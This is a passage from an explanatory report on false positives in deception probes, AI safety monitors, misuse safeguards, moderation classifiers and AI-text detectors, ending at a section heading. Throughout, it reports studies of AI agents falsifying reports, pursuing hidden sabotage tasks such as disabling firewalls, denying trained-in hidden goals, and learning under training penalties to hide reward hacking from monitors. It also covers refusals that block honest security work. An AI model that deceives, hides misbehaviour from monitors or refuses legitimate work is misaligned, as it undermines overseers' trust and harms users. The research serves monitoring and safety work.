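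False positives can also change a model if developers use the detector in training. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a method that sends flagged answers to a more careful and expensive reviewer, so a false positive mainly costs money. Another version penalises a flagged truthful answer as much as a lie. If the detector kept flagging truthful spokespeople, this training would push the model away from telling the truth in that role.

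### From one step to a long task

Agents are models that carry out tasks with software tools, often over many steps. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, gave nine models 477 simulated tasks in apps such as Gmail, Amazon and Venmo. Each task put the agent under pressure, such as an unreadable file or an order from someone in authority. Another model then compared the agent's reports with the record of its actions. Admitting failure did not count as deception.

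The researchers also trained a probe to detect falsification, an explicit claim that the record contradicts. They tested it on runs by Google's Gemini models, 37 with a falsification and 295 without. Because they could not read Gemini's activations, they fed the transcripts to a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed its activations instead. The AUROC was 0.979, but the detection rate depended heavily on the permitted FPR, which they set per neutral turn. The last column below is calculated for a run of 16 turns, the average length in the benchmark.

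| FPR per turn | Falsifying runs detected | Honest runs with a false flag, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (18.9%) | 15% |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (56.8%) | 28% |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) | 56% |

With an FPR of f per step and independent errors, the chance of at least one false flag in n steps is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a tool wrongly flags 1% of honest steps, and its errors are independent, it has an 87% chance of flagging an honest run of 200 steps at least once. To keep that chance at 1%, the tool could wrongly flag only about one step in 20,000.

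Errors within a run are probably correlated, as with several essays by one applicant, because the same unusual file or phrase can cause a false flag at every step. The 200-step run still averages two false flags, but fewer runs have any. If the flags come in bursts of ten, about 18% of honest runs get one. In the extreme case, the tool flags every step of 1% of runs and no step of the others. With clustering, most users get no false flags, but someone who gives an agent the same odd task every day may get one every day.

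Zhang and colleagues' figures suggest that false positives cluster heavily. If their AUROC compares whole runs, at most about 5% of the runs without a falsification can have scored above the 2% threshold, whereas independent errors would have put near 28% above it. If more than about 5% had scored above it, the 16 falsifying runs below the threshold would have ranked below too many of them for the AUROC to reach 0.979. Another possible explanation is that the turns used to set the threshold scored unusually high.

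### Probes against model-based monitors

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) from the safety organisation FAR.AI compared probes with monitors that read an agent's transcript. They trained the probes on about 153,000 transcripts, half of which contained a statement the model had reason to know was false. They then had three large models work on computer systems in a test called BashArena. In some runs the agent also had a secret instruction, such as to disable the firewall.

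After each step, the researchers added the question "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?" and answered it first with "No" and then with "Yes". The suspicion score for that step was the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers. The monitors rated each step from 0 to 100 without seeing the agent's private reasoning. The table gives detection rates at an FPR of 1% per step, with the AUROC in brackets.

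| Agent | Best-documented probe | Claude Haiku 5.5 as monitor | Agent monitoring itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73% (0.980) | 35% (0.976) | 42% (0.957) |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 66% (0.972) | 51% (0.967) | 0% (0.866) |
| Kimi K3 | 92% (0.991) | 48% (0.967) | 76% (0.978) |

On Qwen's runs, the probe and Claude Haiku 5.5 have almost the same AUROC, but the probe catches twice as many guilty steps. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.96 as a monitor but could not be used at this false positive rate. On 4.6% to 11.9% of innocent steps, it gave the maximum score of 100 or its provider blocked the request, and no threshold can separate steps that have the same score.

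Blocked or refused requests can also lead to false positives. In a second test, SHADE-Arena, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to rate about half of the guilty steps by Qwen and about 5% of the innocent ones, mostly because of its provider's rules on hacking. A refusal is therefore some evidence of guilt, but if a company treats every refusal as a flag, it will falsely flag people who do honest security work because of their subject.

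The comparison favours the probes in some ways. The monitors might have done better if they had seen the agent's reasoning, and a company would not know in advance to ask about a hidden side task. When Hollinsworth and colleagues used less specific questions, they got false positives on the long BashArena runs. One of those questions was whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, which honest agents often do, for example by installing a missing program.

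The researchers also set each threshold on the same steps they tested it on, so the false positive rate on new work could be higher. They counted every step before the first act of sabotage as innocent, even though the agent already had its secret instruction, so some of the false positives may have been early warnings.

### Repeating an official position

Hollinsworth and colleagues also put 90 politically sensitive questions to six models developed in China, which often repeat the government's position. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how deceptive each answer was from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only answers rated above 90 or below 10. All four kinds of probe separated the two sets with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. Leaving out the answers in between made the task easier, and people would dispute flags on those answers most often.

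To judge whether a model deceives when it repeats a position it learned in training, Hollinsworth and colleagues look for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model itself believes to be false. They accept three kinds of evidence for such a belief: the conversation already contains the fact, the model states the fact once some pressure is gone, or its training required it to learn the fact. There is some evidence that the political answers fit this definition, because the same model could answer the same question truthfully on one attempt and falsely on another.

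Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) use a stricter standard in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They focus on strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief in someone to achieve an outcome, as a poker player does by bluffing. An opossum that plays dead also misleads, but by instinct. Similarly, a model rewarded for an official answer may produce it without any plan to influence what the reader believes. One test is to vary what the model believes about its audience and see whether the answer changes. A high AUROC can't establish whether the answer is strategic deception, since a probe might be reacting to official phrasing.

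So the same flag can be right or wrong depending on its wording, as with AI-polished essays. "This answer contains a falsehood" is correct if the facts contradict the answer, whatever the model believes. "This model knows better" is a claim about belief, which the probe results support but do not prove. "This model is scheming against its users" would be a false positive if the answer is only a trained habit. Questions about contested judgements rather than events carry a further risk, because the label comes from another company's model, which also has trained-in positions.

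Even a model's belief may depend on the situation. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. Their probe caught 94% of the false denials to those customers, at a false positive rate of 2%. When the model made the same denials to free users, whom it does not steer, the probe flagged 2% of them. The researchers suggest that the character the model adopts for free users "believes" it has no such goal. If so, the probe was right not to flag those denials, although the same model pursues the goal with business customers.

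### Wrong labels in the test sets

To count false positives, researchers must first label each test answer as honest or deceptive. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence. A model told to play a liar may only be following instructions. A prompt can also change what the model believes, so an answer that contradicts its earlier statements may still be sincere.

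In one example, a model was trained on biased data to assess loan applications while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model came to describe applicants from disfavoured countries in harsher words, which the monitor didn't catch. It may have planned to hide the bias, or training may simply have rewarded the harsher wording. A flag for unfair treatment would be correct either way, but a flag for strategic deception would be correct only if the model had planned to hide the bias.

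Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) report in *Caught in the Act* that probes recognised arguments for wrong answers with more than 90% accuracy. They had asked the models to write those arguments, and they concede that this may not produce true deception. The probes may therefore have been recognising compliance with the request, which would leave them untested on lies.

Some labels are wrong. Cooney and colleagues checked Llama 3.3 70B's answers to a set of questions about dangerous subjects, where wrong answers were treated as lies. A second model disagreed with the answer key for 13% of the answers marked honest and 34% of those marked as lies. If the second model is right, even a perfect detector might appear to have a false positive rate of up to 13% on this set.

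Much smaller labelling error rates matter when the target false positive rate is 1%. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of their training labels are wrong. If the same share of the "honest" items in a test set were really lies, a perfect detector would appear to have a false positive rate of 0.74%, about three quarters of the 1% limit.

### Which models draw more false flags

In most of these experiments, each model gets its own probe and its own threshold. Like the separate thresholds for groups A and B, this equalises the FPR across models, at least on the calibration text. It also means these experiments can't measure how many honest answers an old probe would flag after a company updates its model.

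In one of a few direct comparisons, GPT-6.1 Sol monitored the SHADE-Arena runs and gave its top score to about 0.9% of Kimi K3's innocent steps, 1.1% of Qwen's and 3.1% of Nemotron's (counting blocked requests as top scores). If only top scores triggered action, Nemotron's false positive rate would be more than three times Kimi K3's. The agents had the same tasks but approached them differently, so the difference in rates could come from their style, their errors or the length of their runs.

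Length matters a great deal. Hollinsworth and colleagues had Claude Haiku 5.5 label the BashArena steps by fixed rules, and it wrongly marked some honest steps as sabotage. The first two columns of figures below are calculated from their counts.

| Agent | Steps per honest run | Honest steps wrongly marked | Honest runs with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 78 | 0.51% | 23.8% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 101 | 0.22% | 12.4% |
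| Kimi K3 | 49 | 0.26% | 7.2% |

Nemotron has a slightly lower error rate per step than Kimi K3, but its runs are twice as long, and a larger share of them contain an error. Almost all of the errors came from the rules about firewalls. One rule counted deleting any instruction to block traffic as sabotage, even when the deletion was harmless. Such errors would harm people whose honest work involves firewalls, whichever model they use.

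The simplest way to monitor a model is to ask it about itself. Cooney and colleagues asked three ordinary models 160 questions about four hidden behaviours that none of them had been trained to show. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed 31 times, and the two Qwen models did so once and four times. A developer who relied on confessions would needlessly investigate Llama far more often than either Qwen model.

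Nobody seems to have measured whether monitors wrongly flag models from other families more often than their own. In AgentDecept, the judge was Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the two Gemini models received the highest deception rates of the nine, so there is no sign of favouritism. But the benchmark has no separate record of which behaviour was actually deceptive, so the judge's FPR can't be calculated. Monitors can also wrongly flag models from their own family. Nemotron-3 Ultra, monitoring its own BashArena runs, gave the top score to 1.03% of the innocent steps, so it has no usable threshold at a 1% FPR.

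There also seem to be no measurements for models that reason in a language other than English. Natarajan and colleagues ran all their experiments in English. There is a little evidence on the effect of format. When Hollinsworth and colleagues left an agent's earlier reasoning in the transcript, the probes' AUROC fell by between 0.13 and 0.17 for the smallest Nemotron model but changed by less than 0.02 for the largest.

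Finally, the base rate of deception differs between models. Among the runs it could decide, the AgentDecept judge found deception in 24.8% of those by Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.7% of those by GPT-6 Astra and none of those by Claude Opus 5. Suppose a probe flags 5% of honest runs and 57% of deceptive ones, whichever model produced them. About 21% of its flags on Gemini 3.1 Pro would be wrong, compared with 83% of those on GPT-6 Astra and all of those on Claude Opus 5. These errands were designed to tempt the agents, so the share of wrong flags is probably higher in ordinary work.

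## Safety monitors in use at AI companies

Researchers testing a monitor in an experiment know which agents they told to misbehave, so they can count the monitor's mistakes. A company monitoring its own models in use doesn't know in advance which runs are harmless. It learns of a false positive only when someone checks a flag, and outsiders learn of it only if the company publishes the result.

### About 1,000 alerts in tens of millions of runs

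In March 2026, OpenAI published figures on a monitor that uses its GPT-5.4 model to review the work of coding agents inside the company. IT Brief UK reports that the monitor screened tens of millions of runs in five months, and that about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity went to human reviewers. Many of these alerts came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. No alert reached the highest severity.

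These totals limit how high the false positive rate (FPR) could be for alerts that reached a person. Even if the monitor screened only ten million runs and every alert was wrong, reviewers would have received a false alert for roughly one innocent run in 10,000. But the share of alerts that were wrong could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, because the totals don't include how many alerts reviewers upheld.

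Red-teaming makes the share of alerts that are wrong hard to interpret. Suppose a monitor raised 1,000 alerts, of which 600 came from red-teaming and were all correct, while 300 of the 400 about ordinary work were wrong. Only 30% of all alerts would be wrong, but 75% of those about ordinary work would be. The second figure matters more to an employee whose agent has been flagged, so a company would need to report the two kinds of alert separately.

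The totals also leave out staff time. At half an hour each, 1,000 alerts would take 500 hours to review, or 100 hours a month, which is less than one full-time job. A monitor that sent ten times as many alerts would need about six people. These estimates are low if reviewers have to reconstruct what an agent did over several hours.

OpenAI could publish the share of flags that were wrong, even though it has difficulty measuring misses on real traffic. Reviewers only have to record their decisions on the 1,000 alerts to estimate that share. To estimate the miss rate, they would have to search millions of unflagged runs for misbehaviour. If one in 100,000 of those runs contained a serious case, they would read about 100,000 transcripts for each case they found.

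Companies have other ways to get partial evidence on what their monitors miss. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged everything employees had reported, as well as cases they had not noticed. According to IT Brief UK, the company's latest monitor also performed perfectly in a test where an agent tries to sabotage code changes, though OpenAI cautioned that this test is easier for the monitor. Neither result shows how often the monitor wrongly flags ordinary work.

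By October 2026, OpenAI was testing its monitoring system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, auditing current internal traffic, and red-teaming the monitor. Tests on incidents and attacks mainly measure the detection rate, because most of the cases contain behavior the monitor should flag. An audit of ordinary traffic is better suited to measuring false positives, provided the auditors draw some runs at random and don't know which ones the monitor flagged.

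Reports of confirmed incidents are not enough to estimate how often safety monitors raise false alarms. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Six confirmed cases could come from ten investigations or from a thousand. The number of investigations that found no problem would be as useful for estimating false positives as the six reports.

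Anthropic used monitoring for a different purpose in its 2025 pilot risk report, citing it and an alignment audit as evidence that the company's model lacks consistent dangerous goals. Anthropic also considered whether deception could have distorted that evidence. A low number of flags supports the claim only to the extent that the monitor would have caught the model acting on such goals. A company can always reduce the number of flags by raising the threshold, so readers also need the detection rate to judge whether a low count is reassuring.

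### From a score to a paused model

The consequences of a false positive depend on how many stages of review it gets through. The table tracks false flags through a layered system like OpenAI's, in which each stage examines only what the previous one passed on. All the numbers are hypothetical and start from ten million honest runs.

| Stage | Share of honest runs it flags | False flags left | Who bears the error |
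|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 5% | 500,000 | The company, in computing costs |
| Model-based reviewer | 5% | 25,000 | The company, in computing costs |
| Investigative agent | 10% | 2,500 | The company, and employees whose files the agent reads |
| Automated investigation | 20% | 500 | Human reviewers, who must now look |
| Human decision | 10% | 50 | People who lose a tool or get a changed one |

Only one honest run in 200,000 leads to a wrong decision here, even though the probe has a false positive rate of 5%. That rate would be unacceptable if each flag stopped somebody's work. This result depends on each stage clearing most of the false flags it receives. If an unusual but harmless command misleads both the probe and the reviewing model, the second stage helps much less, as with two similar text detectors. Each stage also clears some guilty runs by mistake. Five stages that each keep 90%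 of the guilty runs they receive would together keep only 59%.

Anyone who reads a flagged transcript also reads what the employee asked the agent to do. Employees who work on computer security or on tests of misbehaviour probably produce alarming transcripts more often than those who fix spelling in a manual. If so, colleagues will read more of their work, even if they dismiss every alert.

The timing of a monitor determines whether a false flag interrupts anyone. Companies often review transcripts after an agent has finished. A false positive then takes up the reviewer's time but doesn't delay the user, while a correct flag may come too late to prevent harm. OpenAI wants its responders to be able to intervene before an incident escalates, which leaves less time to check each flag. If a safeguard wrongly blocked 0.1% of honest steps, with independent errors, it would interrupt about 18%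 of 200-step tasks at least once.

After incidents with an unreleased model that worked over long periods, OpenAI also rebuilt its safeguards to consider where a sequence of actions is heading as well as whether each action is allowed. The change was meant to catch more misbehaviour, but it could also prevent some false positives. For example, deleting a firewall rule looks suspicious by itself but may look innocent if the monitor can see that the user asked for a test server to be opened. However, a longer transcript can also cause false positives, because it contains more odd moments that a monitor might mistake for parts of a plan.

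In the same case, OpenAI paused internal use of the model. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes an OpenAI employee who said the company had taken down "a well loved system" for more testing, slowing its own progress. The newsletter separately quotes the journalist Alex Heath, who reported that OpenAI had paused training of its model Astra for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold. According to Heath, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited "various degrees of misalignment" in unreleased models.

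These pauses followed real concerns, not false positives, but they suggest what would happen if a company stopped a model over a mistaken flag. Employees who relied on the model would lose access to it, and customers would wait longer for the next one. A company that expects these losses has a motive to dismiss alerts, while its outside users bear much of the harm if a dismissed alert was correct.

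A mistaken decision can also affect how a company judges later models and monitors. OpenAI built new evaluations from the failures it had observed. If an investigator wrongly upholds a flag and the company turns that run into a test, later models will have to avoid the same harmless behaviour to pass, and later monitors will be judged against the same mistake.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats monitoring during training separately from monitoring during internal deployment. A false flag in deployment affects whoever is using the model at the time. During training, a false flag inconveniences no user, so complaints are unlikely, but it can change what the model learns.

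### When a flag becomes a training penalty

Companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader rewards good attempts. If a monitor's flag lowers the reward, training makes whatever drew the flag less common, which may be the misbehaviour or the words that revealed it.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached a Google model's written reasoning because the grader could see it. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's safety report. Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the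 model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% drop is in wording, and openly discussed hacks may have fallen much less. Suppose the number of hacks rose 26%, as the associated features did. For every 100 hacks at the start, 89 were open and 11 silent. At the end there would be 126, about 80 open and 46 silent. Open hacks would have fallen by only a tenth and silent ones quadrupled, while a manager who tracked only the wording would have seen a large improvement.

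In a similar Google run, after the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning hacks, though it comes from one small run and one comparable run. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) had similarly found that penalising "bad thoughts" leaves most of the misbehaviour in place and teaches models to hide their intent. Google cites its own result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

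Neither company tested the effect of penalising a model over mistaken flags, but the results suggest a risk. A model that is correctly flagged can escape the penalty by behaving better or by hiding what it does. If the flag is wrong, the model has no misbehaviour to give up, so training can only remove something harmless that drew the flag, such as a frank remark in the reasoning or a legitimate way of doing the task.

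Mistaken penalties could easily outnumber correct ones. If a model misbehaves in 0.5% of its attempts, a monitor with an FPR of 1% and a detection rate of 90% will be wrong in 69% of the cases it penalises. How much damage this does depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. Errors that strike honest attempts at random make training noisier without favouring any behaviour. Errors that follow a trait put steady pressure on it:

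expected cost of the trait = penalty × (FPR with the trait − FPR without it)

Suppose a model sometimes writes "this test looks broken, and I should tell the user". The monitor flags 5% of honest attempts that include such a remark and 0.5% of those that don't, and each flag cancels the reward for one completed task. Making the remark then reduces the average reward by 4.5% of the reward for a completed task. Unless the remark raises the model's success rate by at least 4.5 percentage points, training will tend to remove it. Later users would then lose a useful warning, and the safety team would lose an honest record of what the model had noticed.

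Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The paper is motivated by concerns about misaligned traits, but a company could use the same kind of measurement to check whether false flags are making its model less candid. A simpler precaution is to have a person check flags before they affect the reward, which shifts part of the burden of false positives from the model's later users back to the company.

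A mistaken restriction or retraining could also wrong the model itself, but only if the model has interests that matter morally, and people disagree about whether any current AI does. Someone who thinks so would still have to say whose interests they are, because the same model can run as thousands of copies at once, and in the experiment with the fictional cloud provider it seemed to hold different beliefs with different customers. It's also unclear whether retraining would harm those interests, since the new behaviour might suit the model just as well. A company that is unsure could at least keep the old version so that it can undo a mistaken retraining.

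### Users whose legitimate requests look dangerous

Other monitors screen the people who use a model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers monitoring after launch, enforcement against accounts, and safeguards that act while the model is answering. Its misuse safeguards address cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. OpenAI likewise separates monitoring of models inside the company from protection against misuse by outside customers.

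People who work in the subjects that the safeguards cover are the most exposed to false positives. A security engineer may ask a model to find a flaw in a program so that they can fix it, and a criminal may send an identical request. A vaccine researcher's question about how a virus enters cells could also come from someone who wants to cause harm. In a small example from the laboratory, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to rate some innocent agent steps.

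When attackers and defenders send identical requests, no threshold can separate them. The distance between the two groups' requests, measured as it was for human and AI text, is zero, so the false positive rate must be at least as high as the detection rate. A filter that refuses 90% of the attackers' requests also refuses 90% of the defenders'. To do better, the company needs to know something about the person making the request.

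Trusted-access schemes are meant to supply that knowledge. They give approved users capabilities that others don't get. Google's report describes one called the Fairwind Program. In effect, such a scheme sets separate thresholds for two groups, which makes it important who can join.

A company might receive 10,000 requests to find a flaw in some program, 9,900 from defenders and 100 from attackers. Without a verification scheme, it can only refuse them all or allow them all. With one, it might verify the senders of 60% of the defenders' requests and, by mistake, the sender of one attacker's request. If it refuses everyone else, it blocks 99 requests from attackers and 3,960 from defenders. Compared with refusing every request, this lowers the overall false positive rate from 100% to 40%, but the rate is still 100% for unverified defenders.

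Verification can even strengthen the company's case for refusing defenders who remain unverified. At the start, refusing everyone is worthwhile only if helping one attacker is at least 99 times as bad as turning away one defender. Once most defenders have been verified and left the pool, refusing everyone who remains is worthwhile at a ratio of 40. The unverified defenders are behaving as before, but they are now grouped with nearly all the attackers.

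A scheme that requires an employer's confirmation will leave out people such as students, independent researchers, and volunteers who maintain free software. One that accepts identity documents only from certain countries will leave out people from elsewhere, however well qualified they are. Letting refused applicants appeal to a person who can judge unusual applications would help, but the company has to pay for that reviewer, while the applicant bears the delay.

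Penalising accounts for flagged requests can magnify modest differences in FPR. Suppose a service has an FPR of 0.01% per request and suspends users after three flags. If errors are independent, a user who sends 5,000 honest requests a year has a 1.4% chance of losing the account that year. For a security researcher who sends as many requests but has ten times the FPR, the chance is 88%. Waiting for several flags protects people whose errors are rare and scattered, as it would have protected most applicants to the master's programme, but it gives little protection to someone whose daily work repeatedly triggers the same filter.

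### Moderation classifiers and the groups people write about

Moderation classifiers look for hateful, threatening or otherwise unsafe text. Social media companies use them on posts, and AI companies use them on the data customers supply to fine-tune a model, or train it further for their own purposes. A false positive silences the writer of a post, or removes harmless text from a model's training data. A filter that often wrongly flags text about one group can therefore leave the model with fewer harmless examples of text about that group.

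Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, tested four commercial classifiers, mostly on comments with labels for gender, ethnicity, disability and sexual orientation. They compared the share of comments that each tool flagged for a majority group with the share for all the other groups combined. These are the gaps for OpenAI's moderation tool:

| Subject | Majority group | Gap in share flagged |
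|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | Heterosexual | 13.2 points |
| Gender | Male | 7.4 points |
| Ethnicity | White | 5.1 points |
| Disability | Physical disability | 3.3 points |

All four tools had their largest gaps on sexual orientation, and OpenAI's had larger gaps than the others. The labels record the group a comment mentions, which may not be the writer's own, so a gay person describing their own life and someone insulting gay people can get the same label. The measure also ignores direction, so the figures alone don't show which side of each comparison was flagged more.

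A tool can flag comments about one group more often because more of them are abusive, even if its false positive rate is the same for both groups. If OpenAI's tool caught 80% of the abusive comments and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones in each group, a difference of about 18 percentage points in the share of abusive comments would produce the whole gap on sexual orientation. Achara and Chhabra partly address this by repeating the comparison on comments that another program had rated as negative towards the group, and OpenAI's tool again had the largest gaps. But a negative comment can be harmless, and the dataset's toxicity labels would have allowed a direct comparison of false positive rates.

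Google's Cloud Natural Language tool was the fairest by this measure, with gaps close to those of a program that labels comments at random. But it also flagged far more comments than the other tools. A classifier that flags nearly everybody will flag all groups at similar rates, but it is of little use. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 narrowed the gaps for Google's other tool, Perspective, and widened them for Cloud Natural Language.

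Measuring one identity at a time can miss larger gaps. Among comments that mentioned both gender and sexual orientation, the gap on sexual orientation in OpenAI's tool was 17.1 points instead of 13.2. Among those that mentioned gender and ethnicity, the gap on ethnicity was 10.4 points, about twice the original figure, while the gap on gender fell by half. These are different sets of comments, so their content may explain part of the change.

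There is less evidence on language. Achara and Chhabra tested only English and had no labels for dialect, so they couldn't test whether dialect speakers get more false flags than people who make the same remark in standard English. They cite a 2023 paper by Nogara and colleagues, which found that Perspective flags German more than other languages. Their own test suggests that people who write through a translator may also have a problem. When they translated one sentence of a comment into German and back, which was supposed to preserve its meaning, the share of comments that OpenAI's tool flagged changed by about five percentage points. They used an older version of the tool, text-moderation-007, and its successors may be more consistent.

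## Experiments in moving the threshold

Many people run a detector at its default threshold, and most of the deepfake audits used a default of 0.5. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured how this affects people who write their own text. RAID is a benchmark with 14,971 human texts of eight kinds, including news articles, poems and recipes, and more than six million AI texts. The table shows the share of the human texts that eight freely available detectors flagged at four thresholds.

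| Detector | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLTR | 100% | 99.3% | 21.0% | 0.05% |
| LLMDet | 97.9% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 75.3% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 47.3% | 23.2% | 13.1% | 1.7% |
| RoBERTa (trained on ChatGPT text) | 21.6% | 15.8% | 15.1% | 10.4% |
| RoBERTa base (GPT-2 text) | 8.7% | 6.6% | 5.2% | 3.4% |
| RADAR | 7.5% | 3.5% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| RoBERTa large (GPT-2 text) | 6.1% | 2.9% | 1.5% | 0.25% |
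| Binoculars | 0.07% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A threshold of 0.5 is far too loose for GLTR and extremely strict for Binoculars, whose false positive rate on this scale has already fallen to about 5% at a threshold of 0.09. A teacher who leaves the setting unchanged could flag every honest student or none, depending on the tool.

The paper also lists low false positive rates for commercial tools, but some of them conflict with its other results. It lists ZeroGPT as flagging 0.9% of human texts at a threshold of 0.95. Yet at the maximum score of 1.0, ZeroGPT flagged 29% of news articles, 48% of Wikipedia introductions and 52% of recipes, or about 17% of the whole collection.

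The right threshold also depends on what people write. To flag 5% of human texts, the base RoBERTa detector needs a threshold of 0.03 for news and 0.998 for poems. At any setting in between, poets get false flags more often than journalists. *READER* also found that most of its 15 rival detectors became less accurate when they used one threshold for all kinds of text instead of a separate one for each.

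Dugan and colleagues advise calibrating open detectors on human writing of the kind they will screen, and oppose using any detector for discipline. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) shows a sound way to calibrate. It splits the human texts in two, sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores in one half, and measures the false positive rate on the other. This takes a fair amount of text, because even with 1,000 calibration texts, only the ten highest scores determine the threshold, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%.

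Recalibration can also help image detectors. Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, add a single learned number to a detector's score, which has the same effect as moving the threshold. They fit this number on a small sample of the new kind of image and report that detectors perform much better on unfamiliar images without retraining.

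### Fixing the false positive rate first

Jabarian and Imas tested their policy caps (maximum false positive rates) on 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from old novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Four language models each wrote a counterpart to every passage. The table shows how much AI text each detector missed under each cap, with ranges across the four models.

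| Cap on the FPR | Pangram | OriginalityAI | GPTZero | RoBERTa base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0–2.1% | 7.5–51% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 0.1–0.4% | 0.8–23% | 100% | over 99% |
| 1% | 0.05–0.3% | 0.4–14% | 0.2–2.9% | over 99% |
| 5% | 0–0.1% | 0–0.8% | 0.2–2.9% | 97–98% |

Pangram performs almost as well under a strict cap on false positives as under a loose one. OriginalityAI gets steadily worse as the cap tightens, and it does worst on text by Claude Opus 4.

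GPTZero is excellent when its false positive rate (FPR) is capped at 1% and useless when the cap is 0.5%, but that drop depends on about five human passages. Its FPR was 0.71% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, because about 14 human passages scored near the maximum. A 0.5% cap allows only nine false flags. Many AI passages scored as high as those 14, so no threshold could clear the extra five or so and still catch AI text. With 14 errors in 1,992 human passages, GPTZero's true FPR could be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.2%, and another sample might have put it under the cap.

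The sample is also too small to verify the cap of 0.01% in the strictest row. One false flag among 1,992 passages is a rate of 0.05%, five times that cap, and Pangram and OriginalityAI each had one. Jabarian and Imas set the thresholds on the same passages they tested, so new writing could produce more false flags.

These miss rates apply to undisguised AI text. In a separate test with thresholds tuned for accuracy, the rewriting program StealthGPT raised GPTZero's miss rate to between 26% and 77%, depending on the genre and the model, while Pangram's miss rate stayed at or below 5%.

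A larger problem for fairness is that the cap applies to the average over the whole collection. The collection has no record of who was a native speaker, and half of it is fiction. Suppose a university screens 10,000 honest essays, 9,000 by native speakers and 1,000 by second-language writers. If the tool flags 0.2% of the first group and 3% of the second, it makes 18 + 30 = 48 false accusations. The overall FPR is 0.48%, which meets a cap of 0.5%, but second-language writers face six times the cap. In general, if a group makes up a share q of the honest writers, its FPR can be as high as

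cap / q

before the average breaks the cap. For a group that makes up a tenth of the writers, a promise of 0.5% permits up to 5%.

### Formal writers and unfamiliar AI models

A detector may also have to catch text from AI models that did not exist when it was trained. Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, argues that detectors that do this better are less fair to people who write formal, polished English. Detectors recognise text from unfamiliar models mainly by how typical it is, meaning how predictable it is to a language model. Careful human prose is also typical, so the same signal leads detectors to flag it. Across 56 detectors, fairness to formal writers and the ability to catch unfamiliar models had a rank correlation of −0.85, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exactly reversed.

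Smirnov also tested one ELECTRA-based detector at different thresholds. When the threshold allowed a 1% FPR on the reference texts, the detector flagged 40% of formal essays by native English speakers. Raising the threshold until the detector caught only 90% of AI text of a familiar kind reduced that share to 5.5%. But catching 90% of text from unfamiliar models required a much lower threshold, at which the detector flagged 69% of formal human writing from another collection.

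The detectors easily distinguished second-language writers' exam essays from AI text, with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.99, but correcting the grammar of such an essay raised its AI score by 0.15 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. This reverses the usual worry about second-language writers, because someone who works hard to write correct English may move towards the group that gets the false flags.

The correlation may look stronger than it is. Smirnov's chart leaves out 20 detectors that were both unfair and poor at catching new models. Such detectors are evidence against a trade-off, so if the correlation also leaves them out, it would be exaggerated. The pattern also has exceptions. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, which compare a text's predictability with a baseline, did not rank formal human writing as more AI-like than informal writing. However, Binoculars caught far less text from unfamiliar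 models.

The best commercial tools also do not fit the pattern well. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human-written passages in Jabarian and Imas's test, which included news and résumés, and missed at most 2.7% of the AI text. GPTZero's strictest label was rarely wrong on the older admissions essays.

Smirnov's results suggest an explanation. The only remedy that worked was to train a detector on labelled examples of formal human writing, and Pangram already retrains its detector on human texts it has wrongly flagged. Such training protects the kinds of writers whose texts a company has collected. In Smirnov's tests, calibrating a detector on formal essays cut the share flagged from 68% to 42%, but aggressive training of this kind could push another group's rate as high as 80%. Companies may also have trained their commercial tools on text from the AI models that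 researchers later used to test them, so the good results don't show how the tools would treat formal writers when a new model appears.

### A separate threshold for each group

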